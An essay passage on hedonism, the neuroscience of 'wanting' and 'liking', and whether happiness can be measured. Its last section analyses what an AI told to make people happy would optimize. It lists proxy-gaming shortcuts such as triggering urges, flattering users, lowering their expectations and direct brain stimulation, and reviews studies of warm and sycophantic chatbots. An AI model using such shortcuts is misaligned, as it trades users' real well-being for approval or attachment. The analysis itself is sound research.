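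Because expectations matter, a smaller reward can make someone happier than a larger one. Suppose Nadia and Tom both have a baseline of 50, a weight of 4 for expected value and a weight of 8 for prediction error, and each takes one gamble:

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | £0 or £2 | £3 or £6 |
| Expected value | £1 | £4.50 |
| Actual result | £2 | £3 |
| Prediction error | +£1 | −£1.50 |
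| Happiness | 50 + 4 + 8 = 62 | 50 + 18 − 12 = 56 |

Tom wins more money but ends up less happy. Since the prediction error is the result minus the expected value, each pound won adds 8 points in this example, and each pound expected takes away 8 − 4 = 4. But expecting more is pleasant until the result comes. If neither learned the result, the equation would put Nadia at 54 and Tom at 68. In one version of the experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of half the gambles, and good prospects still made people happier. After a long wait, Tom might therefore have had more total happiness than Nadia, measured by Edgeworth's area.

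The equation explained 47 percent of the variation in an average participant's ratings. Participants finished about £8.50 richer than they started but no happier. The pattern was the same among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones for points instead of money. A preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's online replication record, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

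In the original task, a larger win was usually also a larger surprise. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, later separated the size of a reward from its probability in a task where people had to learn which option paid out more often. Happiness followed surprises about whether people won, which helped them learn, but not surprises about how much they won. The best equation may therefore depend on what people are doing, which makes it harder to use one equation as a general measure of happiness.

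The equation also describes how happiness ratings respond to events and does not measure happiness from brain activity. In the original study, activity in the lower striatum during the gambles predicted later ratings. But when people were asked how happy they were, their answers were related to activity in the right front part of the insula, not in the lower striatum. A test of whether the gambles affected happiness through activity in the striatum was not significant.

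Dopamine may still influence happiness. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, a drug that raised dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Dopamine may add to some felt pleasures, as with music, even if it adds nothing to the pleasure of tasting sugar.

### Do the signals encode value at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely assigns values to options, even for making choices. They point out that some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the same reward weakly when the alternative is better and strongly when it is worse. Such cells seem to show which option an animal prefers, not how much any option is worth.

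They also argue that an animal could learn to choose well without storing values. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that only strengthens successful actions might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would always pick the third action, which is one of the best, but nobody could tell from these strengths that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

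Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that such a system still needs a common scale while it is learning. To strengthen the right actions, it must register that some bring more reward than others, even when the rewards are of different kinds. People also use rules of thumb that ignore most of the facts about their options, but Sripada cites evidence that people learn which rules are worth using by weighing accuracy against time and effort.

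Sripada defends the role of value in decision-making well, but the defence offers little help to someone building a hedonimeter. On this account, the value scale may not be used at the moment of choice, which is when researchers often look for it. Sripada also defines value by its role in decisions and sets aside how it relates to pleasure. Hayden and Niv likewise note that value inferred from preferences covers "wanting" but not "liking". The dispute is about decision utility, whichever side is right.

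Hayden and Niv propose a test that a measure of pleasure should also pass. If cells encode amounts of value, two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. For pleasure, the test would have to use amounts of enjoyment instead of juice, because a second glass is rarely as enjoyable as the first.

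### From brain activity to pleasure

Even if a region reliably becomes active during pleasure, its activity may be poor evidence that someone is feeling pleasure. Suppose half of all moments are pleasant, and the region is active in 80% of the pleasant moments and 40% of the others. Then a third of the moments when it is active are not pleasant.

Importance is one likely source of such errors. A large prize is better than a small one, but it also attracts more attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that studies using only rewards cannot separate value from importance. Adding punishments helps, because a large loss is important but bad.

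Another test is whether activity falls as people eat their fill of a food. Activity does fall in the part of the orbitofrontal cortex that tracks pleasantness most closely, but Berridge and Kringelbach report that activity nearer the midline does not fall when a reward loses its appeal. A signal that passed both tests, and also stayed the same when only "wanting" changed, would be a much better candidate for a meter.

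Researchers would still have to calibrate a brain measure of happiness against something, and the obvious choice is people's own reports. A critic may then ask why anyone needs the scanner, since its results add nothing when they match the reports and there seems to be no reason to trust them when they don't.

Thermometer readings had to match people's sense of hot and cold roughly before anyone would accept that they measured temperature. People came to trust thermometers over their own sense of touch because the readings also matched one another and predicted when water would freeze. Kahneman and colleagues suggest combining reports of pleasure with facial expressions and bodily signs, and relying on what these measures share. A brain signal that fitted this shared pattern well could likewise reasonably correct an occasional careless rating of pleasure.

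It is harder to see how a brain signal could overrule everything a person sincerely says about their feelings. If a scanner showed great pleasure in someone who insisted on feeling none, the person might be overlooking a faint feeling, or the scanner might be detecting unfelt "liking". Deciding between these explanations requires a theory of what pleasure is, which calibrating the scanner cannot provide.

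Self-reports can also be imperfect measures of pleasure. Participants in the gambling study might have rated how well they were doing instead of how they felt. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with each person's earnings always on the screen, and recent expectations and surprises still predicted the ratings. That makes it less likely that people were just estimating their winnings. However, a slider marked from "very unhappy" to "very happy" may measure something broader than pleasure.

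### Comparing one person with another

Two people who both rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 may not feel equally happy. Berridge and Kringelbach note that someone who has been through childbirth or a severe injury may rate the same pain lower than someone who has not, because the worst pain they can imagine is worse. The baseline in the happiness equation has the same problem. If Nadia's baseline is 50 and Tom's is 70, Tom may be a happier person, or he may just put the slider further to the right for the same feeling.

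Kahneman and colleagues think people's scales are more alike than this suggests. Ratings of sweetness or of electric shocks rise with the strength of the stimulus in much the same way from person to person. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. The peak and end of the observer's estimates predicted the patients' later judgments, with a correlation of 0.71. An observer could hardly have predicted them so well if everyone used the scale in a completely different way.

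Still, a correlation cannot rule out every difference in how intensely people feel pain. If half the patients felt every pain twice as intensely as the others but groaned and answered in the same way, the observer's estimates would match the patients' ratings just as well. A brain scan would not obviously reveal the difference, because nobody knows whether equal activity in two brains means equal pleasure.

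Edgeworth's solution was to take the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit, and to count every such unit equally, whoever feels it. He admitted he could not prove this axiom. It also implies, strangely, that if a trained taster can notice twenty steps between a dull wine and a superb one, and a beginner only five, the superb wine increases the taster's pleasure four times as much as the beginner's. The taster may really gain that much more pleasure, but may simply be better at telling small differences apart.

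Edgeworth answered those who reject all comparisons of pleasure between people by pointing out that comparing one's own pleasures at different times involves similar difficulties. A woman who says she was happier at twenty than she is at sixty is relying on memory and on a scale that may have shifted, yet few people conclude that her statement is meaningless. Rough comparisons between people may be reasonable too, especially when the difference is large, as between someone enjoying a concert and someone with a kidney stone.

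### What it would take to add up happiness

Adding up happiness requires a scale with equal steps, so that going from 1 to 2 means the same increase in pleasure as going from 5 to 6. Knowing only which moments are better isn't enough. Suppose one evening has two hours rated 4 and 4, and another has two rated 1 and 6. The first evening has the higher total, 8 to 7. Squaring the ratings keeps every hour in the same order, but the totals become 32 and 37, so the second evening now has the higher total.

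Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that any such scale covers everything people value. In one of their examples, a university must choose between a better researcher and a better teacher, and no general "academic quality" determines how much teaching makes up for how much research. Pleasures might also lack a common measure. Someone may know which of two baths was nicer, and which of two concerts, without there being any answer to how many baths a concert is worth. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced brain activity scaled to the same range. A shared range would help the brain choose between them, but it doesn't show that equal activity means equal pleasure.

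A meter would also need a true zero to compare periods of different lengths. Two hours at 4 total 8 and three hours at 2 total 6, so the shorter period contains more happiness. If the true zero were three points lower, the totals would be 14 and 15, and the longer period would contain more. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise a neutral state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. That state is a plausible zero, and it is easier to identify than equal steps on the scale.

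Finally, the meter would have to cover everything that affects how someone feels, and add up periods that may influence each other. *Back to Kahneman* argues that experiences meeting these conditions may be hard to find. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, for example, people's happiness varied with their partner's winnings as well as their own. Experiences also affect later ones. A safari may be tiring but give someone years of good stories, so a meter that ran only during the trip would miss much of the pleasure it brought.

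## Whether hedonism can keep, divide or give up the idea of pleasure

Edgeworth's instrument would record one quantity, and hedonists usually assume that there is one quantity to record. Research on reward gives some reason to doubt it. "Wanting" and "liking" have different causes, "liking" arises at several places in the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether a cold beer and a warm beach have any feeling in common. Someone could turn these doubts into an argument against hedonism:

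1. Hedonism can be true only if pleasure is one kind of thing.
2. A mental state is one kind of thing only if it has one basis in the brain.
3. Pleasure has no single basis in the brain.
4. So pleasure is not one kind of thing, and nothing in anyone's life is what hedonists say is good.

Philosophers call an argument like this eliminative because it recommends dropping an idea instead of correcting it. Hedonists could reject one of its premises and keep the ordinary idea of pleasure. They could also divide pleasure into parts, or give up the idea and value something else.

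### Does pleasure have one basis in the brain?

Several hotspots can belong to one system, so their number doesn't establish premise 3. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (Crisp and Kringelbach 2017) defends the "bolt-on view", on which an experience becomes pleasant when activity in a common pleasure circuit accompanies it. On the rival dissimilarity view, no circuit is common to all pleasures.

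They argue against John Stuart Mill, who thought some kinds of pleasure more valuable than others. Mill held that people who know both kinds would not trade the pleasures of the intellect for any amount of bodily pleasure. But if the same circuit makes both an opera and a glass of lemonade pleasant, it is harder to believe that they are pleasant in two different ways.

Crisp and Kringelbach rely mainly on the overlap in brain scans, which is weaker evidence than it looks. They add that evolution tends to reuse old circuits instead of building new ones. This is a sensible expectation, but evolution also alters what it reuses, as when a forelimb became a bat's wing. They also argue that a common currency would make pleasures easier to compare, just as choosing between pictures of two apples is easier than choosing between pictures of an apple and an orange. But a common scale used to choose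 between options need not measure how pleasant they are.

Research on pain gives another reason for caution about a common circuit. Corns (2017), in *Why pain is not a natural kind*, argues that every pain results from many mechanisms, including those for memory and thought, which combine differently each time. Aspirin reduces inflammation, for example, so it does little for a headache that depends mostly on something else. Pleasure may be similar. Enjoying an old song depends on memories, expectations and perhaps the company, and the hotspots may be only one of the mechanisms involved. If so, premise 3 is true, and hedonists will have to find fault with another part of the argument.

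### Keeping pleasure

Premise 2 is too strict if "one basis" means one place or one chemical, because several brain sites could produce one kind of state by doing the same job. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and others contain an electronic sensor, but both are thermostats because they turn on the heating when a room gets cold. Neuroscientists already classify parts of the brain by function, and Pober notes that they identify the reward system itself this way.

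It is less clear what the common job would be. In rats, the hotspots amplify a positive reaction to a taste, and that reaction also depends on what the body needs. Perhaps the job is to register that something is good for the animal at that moment. But a brain could do this without producing any feeling, so hedonists who value only felt pleasure cannot define pleasure by this job alone.

Hedonists can instead say that pleasures belong together because they all feel good. Crisp and Kringelbach hold this view, and report that lemonade and music please them in much the same way. If two unrelated mechanisms produced exactly the same good feeling, a hedonist would have no reason to care which one was active. Premise 2 would then be false for the kind of unity hedonism needs, however many mechanisms there are.

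Hedonists who take this view again need the felt quality that Sidgwick could not find, and brain research can do little to help them find it. Even a shared quality would not be enough to let them add pleasures up. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* separates two questions: whether all pleasures have something in common, and whether a single scale can rank them. Kagan's comparison of pleasantness with loudness suggests that a single scale can, but Roger Crisp compares pleasantness to being coloured. Red and blue are both colours, but red is not more coloured than blue. If pleasantness is like being coloured, hedonists can say that only one thing is good, but not that an evening contained more of it than the morning did.

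Broi (2022), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, thinks introspection is unlikely to settle what pleasures have in common. Someone enjoying a peach cannot tell just by attending to the enjoyment whether it is a separate feeling or a dimension of the whole experience. Broi suggests asking whether pleasure is a natural kind, a category that reflects real divisions in the world and not just how people sort things. Gold is a standard example, because if one piece of pure gold melts at a certain temperature, other pieces probably will too.

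Pleasure is usually felt, wanted and judged good. Most theories take one of these features as the essence of pleasure and try to explain the others. Broi proposes looking for a mechanism that explains why all three occur together, as water's chemical structure explains why it is transparent and drinkable.

A state could then count as pleasure without having every feature. A rat's enjoyment of sugar might qualify even if the rat had no urge to get more. This would suit scientists, but hedonists would still have to say which feature makes pleasure good. If they choose the feeling, the mechanism matters to them only when it produces that feeling.

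### Dividing pleasure

Sizer thinks the word "pleasure" covers two things, the excitement of seeking something and the contentment of having it. She connects the first with the dopamine system behind "wanting" and the second with the opioid system behind "liking". Philosophers have long disagreed about whether pleasure is eager engagement or satisfied rest, and she thinks this is because each side has described one of pleasure's two facets.

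Others made a similar distinction long before dopamine was discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Buddhist commentary in which a hot, weary traveller in the desert hears of a pool in a shady wood and then sees it. The traveller's joy at that point differs from the pleasure of using the pool and resting beside it. Meditators were said to prefer the second kind as less coarse, and Epicurus likewise ranked freedom from want above the pleasure of satisfying it.

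Sizer considers whether pleasure could be just one of the two systems. If pleasure were "wanting", a drug user with a strong craving would be feeling great pleasure, but the craving is wretched. If pleasure were "liking", the traveller's excitement at seeing the pool would not be a pleasure, though it surely feels like one. She concludes that pleasure is the interplay of both systems.

It is unclear how much interplay between the two systems Sizer requires. If both must be active, someone who enjoys soup without any drive to get it, as Owen does, has no pleasure in it, which is very hard to accept. If activity in either is enough, miserable cravings count as pleasures after all. Sizer says activity in either system feels good, but this does not fit her description of craving.

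### Is "wanting" sometimes pleasant?

Panksepp's SEEKING system is much like Berridge's "wanting". Panksepp thought it took part in the pursuit of everything "from nuts to knowledge", and described the feeling it produces as "excited, euphoric anticipation". Berridge has written that "wanting" can make the world seem a better and brighter place. Sizer mentions two patients who stimulated electrodes in their own brains and reported that it felt good.

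But another of the patients with electrodes pressed frantically to reach an orgasm that never came, and Fischman's volunteers worked for cocaine they could not feel. So "wanting" can apparently be pleasant, unpleasant or unfelt.

Suppose a man is waiting on a platform for his wife, whom he hasn't seen for months. The board shows that her train will arrive in four minutes, and he is happy and restless. Then the train is cancelled. He may long to see her just as much as before, but the longing has become painful. If equally strong "wanting" can feel delightful or awful, its strength does not determine how pleasant it is.

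The pleasure of looking forward to something may come from "liking". When the man pictures his wife stepping off the train, the image itself may please him, as the sight of the lever seemed to please the salt-starved rats before any salt arrived. The excitement Panksepp describes would then combine "wanting" and "liking", and only the "liking" would be pleasant. Alternatively, "wanting" may itself feel good as long as the goal seems within reach.

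Researchers could test these explanations by giving people either an opioid blocker or a dopamine blocker and asking how pleasant it is to wait for a treat. If only the opioid blocker made the wait less pleasant, that would support the first explanation. The experiments with music suggest that the dopamine blocker might also make it less pleasant.

Hedonists who value felt pleasure can accept either result. They can count the man's first four minutes as good for him and the rest as bad, whatever the cause. They need to divide pleasure only if the excitement and the contentment have no pleasantness in common.

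### Weighing the parts

Suppose they do have none in common, and that researchers can somehow score each from 0 to 10. Mara spends one day searching a marsh for a rare bird, which she glimpses at dusk, and another day lying beside a lake:

| | Excitement | Contentment | Sum | Sum with contentment doubled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Lake | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

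The day at the marsh was better if the two feelings count equally, but the day at the lake was better if a point of contentment is worth more than 1.25 points of excitement. A hedonist who divides pleasure this way must therefore say how much each part counts.

Some comparisons do not need a weight. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. So a second day at the marsh with scores of 8 and 3 would be better than the first. But the principle cannot rank the marsh and the lake, because each is better in one respect.

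Sizer suggests that happiness requires a balance between the two systems, and multiplying the scores is one way to reward balance. The lake then scores higher. It also no longer matters if one feeling is scored out of 10 and the other out of 100, since this changes both products by the same factor. But an evening of perfect contentment with no excitement would be worth nothing, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

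We could not work out which rule to use by measuring the two brain systems more precisely. Mill's method was to ask people who have experienced both pleasures which they prefer. That method is especially weak here because preferences partly depend on "wanting". Someone with a very reactive dopamine system might choose the marsh every time even though they enjoy it less than the alternative.

Hedonists could say that the weights given to excitement and contentment depend on how good each feels. But then the two share a felt goodness, and pleasure has two sources instead of two kinds. If they share no felt goodness, it is not obvious that the theory is still hedonism. Alwood (2017) argues in *How Pleasures Make Life Better* that anyone who accepts distinct kinds of pleasure, each good independently of the others, has given up hedonism for a theory with several basic goods.

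Labukt, who thinks there may be several pleasant feelings, finds such a view fairly plausible. The view keeps much of hedonism's appeal, since it still implies that nothing benefits a person without affecting how their life feels. But hedonists who accept it can no longer say that everything good for people is good for the same reason. They must also explain why the list stops at two. If excitement and contentment can be good without having any pleasantness in common, perhaps the experience of understanding a proof is good too, even when it isn't pleasant.

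### Giving up pleasure

Pober describes a rule that Paul Griffiths applied to mental terms in 1997. Under this rule, scientists should stop using a term that is supposed to name one natural kind if it turns out to cover two. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different chemical compositions. Griffiths argued that "emotion" is another such term, because basic emotions such as anger are automatic programmes that raise the heart rate and change facial expressions, while others depend on more complex thought. By the same rule, neuroscientists should drop "pleasure" if it covers both "wanting" and "liking".

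Dividing the idea of pleasure makes good sense in science. Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade, but a chemist who analyses a piece of jadeite learns little about nephrite. A doctor who reads that a drug increases "pleasure" might give it to a patient who no longer enjoys food, even though the drug only makes rats work harder for sugar. Many neuroscientists already make a similar division by writing about "wanting" and "liking" separately.

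The rule is harder to apply to ethics, because Pober states it for "scientific/explanatory" vocabulary and many categories that matter in practice are not natural kinds. Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, but "poison" is a useful word for both because they do harm, which gives a parent the same reason to keep them away from a child. Hedonists likewise need pleasures to share whatever makes them good, and this could be a feeling that no science would treat as a single kind. Premise 1 is true only if "one kind of thing" means just that pleasures share this good-making feature, and premise 2 is not plausible on that reading.

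Defining pleasure as any feeling worth having for its own sake would give all pleasures something in common, but it might also make grief at a friend's funeral a pleasure, since some people think such grief is worth feeling. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, argues that "pleasure" should not be a general term for valuable experiences, and thinks that experiences can be good in ways other than being pleasant.

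Pain is a useful comparison because philosophers have already debated whether to eliminate the concept. In *Eliminativism Redux*, Gligorov (2025) explains that Valerie Hardcastle wants to replace the everyday concept of pain with two others, one for a system that monitors the body for damage and one for a system that suppresses the first system's signals, for example when an animal has to flee. Corns wants scientists, but not everyone else, to stop generalising about pain. She insists that pains are real and that a good doctor should take a patient's report of one seriously.

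In Gligorov's view, everyday talk about pain is a theory that evidence can overturn, so if scientists dropped the category, ordinary speakers would eventually have to drop it too. Gligorov thinks neither group needs to, because the everyday concept already changes as neuroscience does. But even if people stopped using the word "pain", a migraine would be no easier to bear. The argument for eliminating pleasure would also apply to suffering, and it is very hard to believe that nothing bad is happening to someone with a migraine just because several mechanisms are producing it, which is a good reason to think the argument contains a mistake.

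Hedonists who give up the idea of pleasure can still hold that only experience matters. Broi suggests that if pleasure is not a natural kind, philosophers could look for related kinds that cover many of the same cases. Felt contentment might be one such kind and excited interest another. But philosophers would then need new arguments that each is good, because they could no longer rely on the plausible thought that pleasure is good.

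### Is pleasure's value an illusion?

Even if pleasure is one kind of thing, neuroscience might explain away the appearance that it is good. Perhaps people are built to pursue certain experiences, and those experiences seem good only because people pursue them. This is called a debunking argument, because it explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true.

In *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, Katz thinks the science may support pleasure's apparent value instead. If pleasure seemed good only because people pursued it, it should seem less good as they pursue it less. But people can still enjoy things when they have become less inclined to pursue them, as did the apathetic Parkinson's patients who still rated milkshakes normally. Katz adds that basing all reasons on desire has a serious drawback, because someone too depressed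 to want anything that treatment could bring would have no reason to accept it.

Katz concedes that some good feelings may be projections of desire. The excitement of seeking is the most likely example. When dopamine makes a new coat look wonderful in a shop window, the coat's apparent value may be an illusion that disappears once the coat is in the wardrobe. But the excitement may still have been pleasant, and enjoying it may still have been good.

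A more general debunking argument is that natural selection would have favoured animals that treated pleasure as good whether or not it really was. Katz replies that pleasure and suffering probably give fairly reliable information about an animal's condition, and that parents use their infants' displays of both to keep them fed and warm. This is plausible, but pleasure could accurately indicate health without indicating what is good for its own sake.

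Katz also suggests that pleasure's value may be nothing over and above the experience. If so, anyone who feels pleasure is already aware of its value and needs no other evidence of it. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* objects that pleasure is just another natural thing and that feeling it is just another way of detecting one. On this view, someone can know exactly what pleasure is like without thereby learning that they ought to pursue it.

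The objection shows that Katz has not proved that pleasure is good, but it applies equally to knowledge, friendship, satisfied desire and anything else that might be good. Someone who accepts no value without a proof from natural facts will have to reject them all. The judgement that agony is bad for the person in it is one of the hardest to give up for anyone who starts by trusting some judgements about value, and the research on dopamine and hotspots does not explain it away.

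## What an AI told to make people happy would optimize

Engineers who want an AI system to make people happy have to give it something to measure, so they have to be more definite about what pleasure is, and whether it is one kind of thing, than people who are just enjoying it. Whatever they choose will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. Chatbot developers already commonly train models to give answers that people prefer in short, separate conversations, using this approval as a proxy for whether the answers did people any good.

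A proxy can be reliable until someone tries to increase it. A waiter's tips are a fair guide to how much diners enjoyed their evening, but less so once the waiter learns that drawing a smiley face on the bill increases tips. An AI system that tries thousands of variations on millions of people is likely to find many such tricks.

### Six measures of happiness

The obvious proxies for happiness reflect different things, and each has its own shortcut:

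| Proxy | What it mainly reflects | A shortcut for raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and return visits | "Wanting", habit and considered goals | Send cues that trigger an urge |
| Ratings just after an interaction | Enjoyment, with extra weight on the ending | Finish with a compliment |
| Facial expression | "Liking" reactions, and politeness | Tell jokes all day |
| Brain signals | Expected value, importance or pleasure, depending on the signal | Stimulate the brain directly |
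| Life-satisfaction reports | A person's judgement of their life as a whole | Persuade people to expect less |
| Endorsement on reflection | Considered preferences | Talk people into approving |

Suppose Leo has a free hour every evening and an AI system helps him plan it. He can watch short videos, take a bath or coach a children's football team. Coaching leaves him cold and tired, though the children make him laugh. The bath helps him sleep, which makes the rest of his life a little better. The system might record the following:

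| Measure | Videos | Bath | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings he chose it last month | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| His rating just afterwards, out of 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Smiles per hour | 18 | 2 | 25 |
| Brain response when offered it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Change in life satisfaction after a month of it | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| How glad he is, on reflection, to have spent time on it, out of 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

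The six measures rank the three activities in all six possible orders. Averaging the ranks produces a three-way tie, because each activity comes first twice, second twice and last twice. The engineers could break the tie by giving some measures more weight, but they would then be deciding for themselves what matters most in Leo's life.

Real measures agree more often than this. Someone who loves a film usually smiles during it, rates it highly and is glad to have seen it. But a system can also change Leo's options. If its goal is to increase how often he chooses something, it can alert him to a new video just as he starts running the bath.

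### Chatbots that act like friends

Measures that agree at first may diverge later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this in two randomized trials with 3,534 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

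All participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, which outside researchers can modify. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity during a conversation. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, expressed emotions, described experiences it had never had and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The trials used five settings, from −1 (the most distant) to +1 (the warmest). In simulated tests, steered models changed little when users asked them to change their manner, whereas models given only written instructions about their manner changed a great deal.

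The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. The memory made little difference to most results.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from ratings of the warm models, which fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the distant models rose by slightly more. People did not find the warm models more helpful than the distant ones.

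Once a week, participants also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster with warmer ones. By the end of the month, people who had used the warm models were about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future. A single session had no clear effect on that inclination a month later.

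The warm models did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into a score for each. After four weeks, the warm and distant groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health. The trial was large enough to make a benefit of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. The warm models did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month.

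People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the personal conversations may not have harmed them. Compared with people in a separate trial who had only one session, those who discussed politics seemed to improve, while those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

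Individual responses varied widely. For 45 percent of people, liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting both increased. For 23 percent, sadness increased while liking fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. These figures may sound more alarming than they should, because the classification counted any rise or fall in a person's scores, however slight.

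People liked the +0.5 setting best and found +1 slightly too warm. The +0.5 setting also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that made people most attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.3.

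### Were these "wanting" and "liking"?

Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", but they measured neither the way animal researchers do. They measured "wanting" with the statement about sadness. But a person can be drawn to something by incentive salience without being sad. People can also be sad when something ends because they enjoyed it, as on the last day of a holiday. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, which fits this explanation quite well.

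The "liking" measure has a similar problem. It combined ratings of how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was. Likeability is a judgement about the chatbot, though enjoyment probably influences it. The engagement rating is an even less clear measure of pleasure, because a chatbot can hold someone's attention without pleasing them, and "wanting" also makes things grab attention.

As a behavioural measure, the researchers let participants finish immediately at the end of the study or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay. Of those who had used it for a month, 44 percent chose to say goodbye. Averaged across the settings, however, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a distant one. Attendance at the daily sessions does not measure how strongly people were drawn to the chatbot, because the researchers paid them to attend.

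An experiment closer to the animal ones would give people free access to the chatbot after the paid sessions, record how quickly they responded to a notification, and ask them during each conversation how much they were enjoying it. If people who had used a warm model responded faster but enjoyed the conversations less, that would look much more like incentive sensitization. The existing trials give good evidence that approval, attachment and well-being can diverge in people who use chatbots, but little evidence about which brain processes are responsible.

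### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic chatbots in five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In the longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks.

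People felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the other chatbots, and they found it more understanding and helpful. But they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, although they spent just as much time with them. They rated these dealings 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who had used the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeable chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families. People who used the neutral chatbot rated how well other people understood them 0.56 points higher than how well the chatbot did. Among those who used the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points.

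This explanation is plausible, but the difference in satisfaction is small and the researchers planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They also chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A chatbot that always agrees may do less damage when someone wants advice about a birthday present.

A shorter study supports the same conclusion. After discussing a problem in one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it, and felt less need to discuss it further.

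People may still prefer such a chatbot. When 500 volunteers briefly tried all three kinds without being told which was which, 55 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A system that maximized how often people chose it would therefore learn to agree with them.

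Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them grew over three weeks in Ibrahim's study but declined over four weeks in Kirk's. The studies used different chatbots, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Neither study found that the more appealing chatbot improved emotional well-being. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues likewise reported in 2025 that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that the advice does not improve their well-being.

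If an agreeable chatbot does make a user's friends seem less satisfying, ratings of the chatbot will not show it. The engineers would have to ask about the rest of the user's life, and keep asking for weeks.

### Should the system aim at pleasure?

Better measurement would not tell the engineers what to aim for. Pleasure is an obvious candidate, but there is a well-known argument against it:

1. People want things besides pleasure, such as finishing a novel or seeing their children do well.
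2. A system that serves people should give them what they want.
3. So it should not aim only at pleasure.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is that many people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. But they may refuse partly because they prefer the life they are used to or suspect that the machine will break down. The argument's defenders therefore add that "wanting" can make people pursue things they hardly enjoy.

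That evidence weakens premise 2 by making it much less obvious that a system should give people whatever they want. Premise 2 also assumes something like a desire theory of well-being, so a hedonist can accept premise 1 and still think a system should supply only the pleasure.

A system that took this view might stimulate people's brains directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. Whether this would make a person happy depends on what the system stimulated. The early electrode experiments suggest that a system that measured happiness by button presses could mistake craving for pleasure. If the stimulation produced lasting felt pleasure, the person would be happy in the hedonist's sense, but many people would still think such a life lacked most of what makes life worth living.

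Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest a less direct use for brain research: giving AI systems some initial knowledge of human motivation, so that they don't have to infer everything from behaviour. They tentatively divide human values into three groups: reward systems that all mammals share, such as play and care; human elaborations of these, such as storytelling and gift giving; and the products of thousands of years of reflection and culture.

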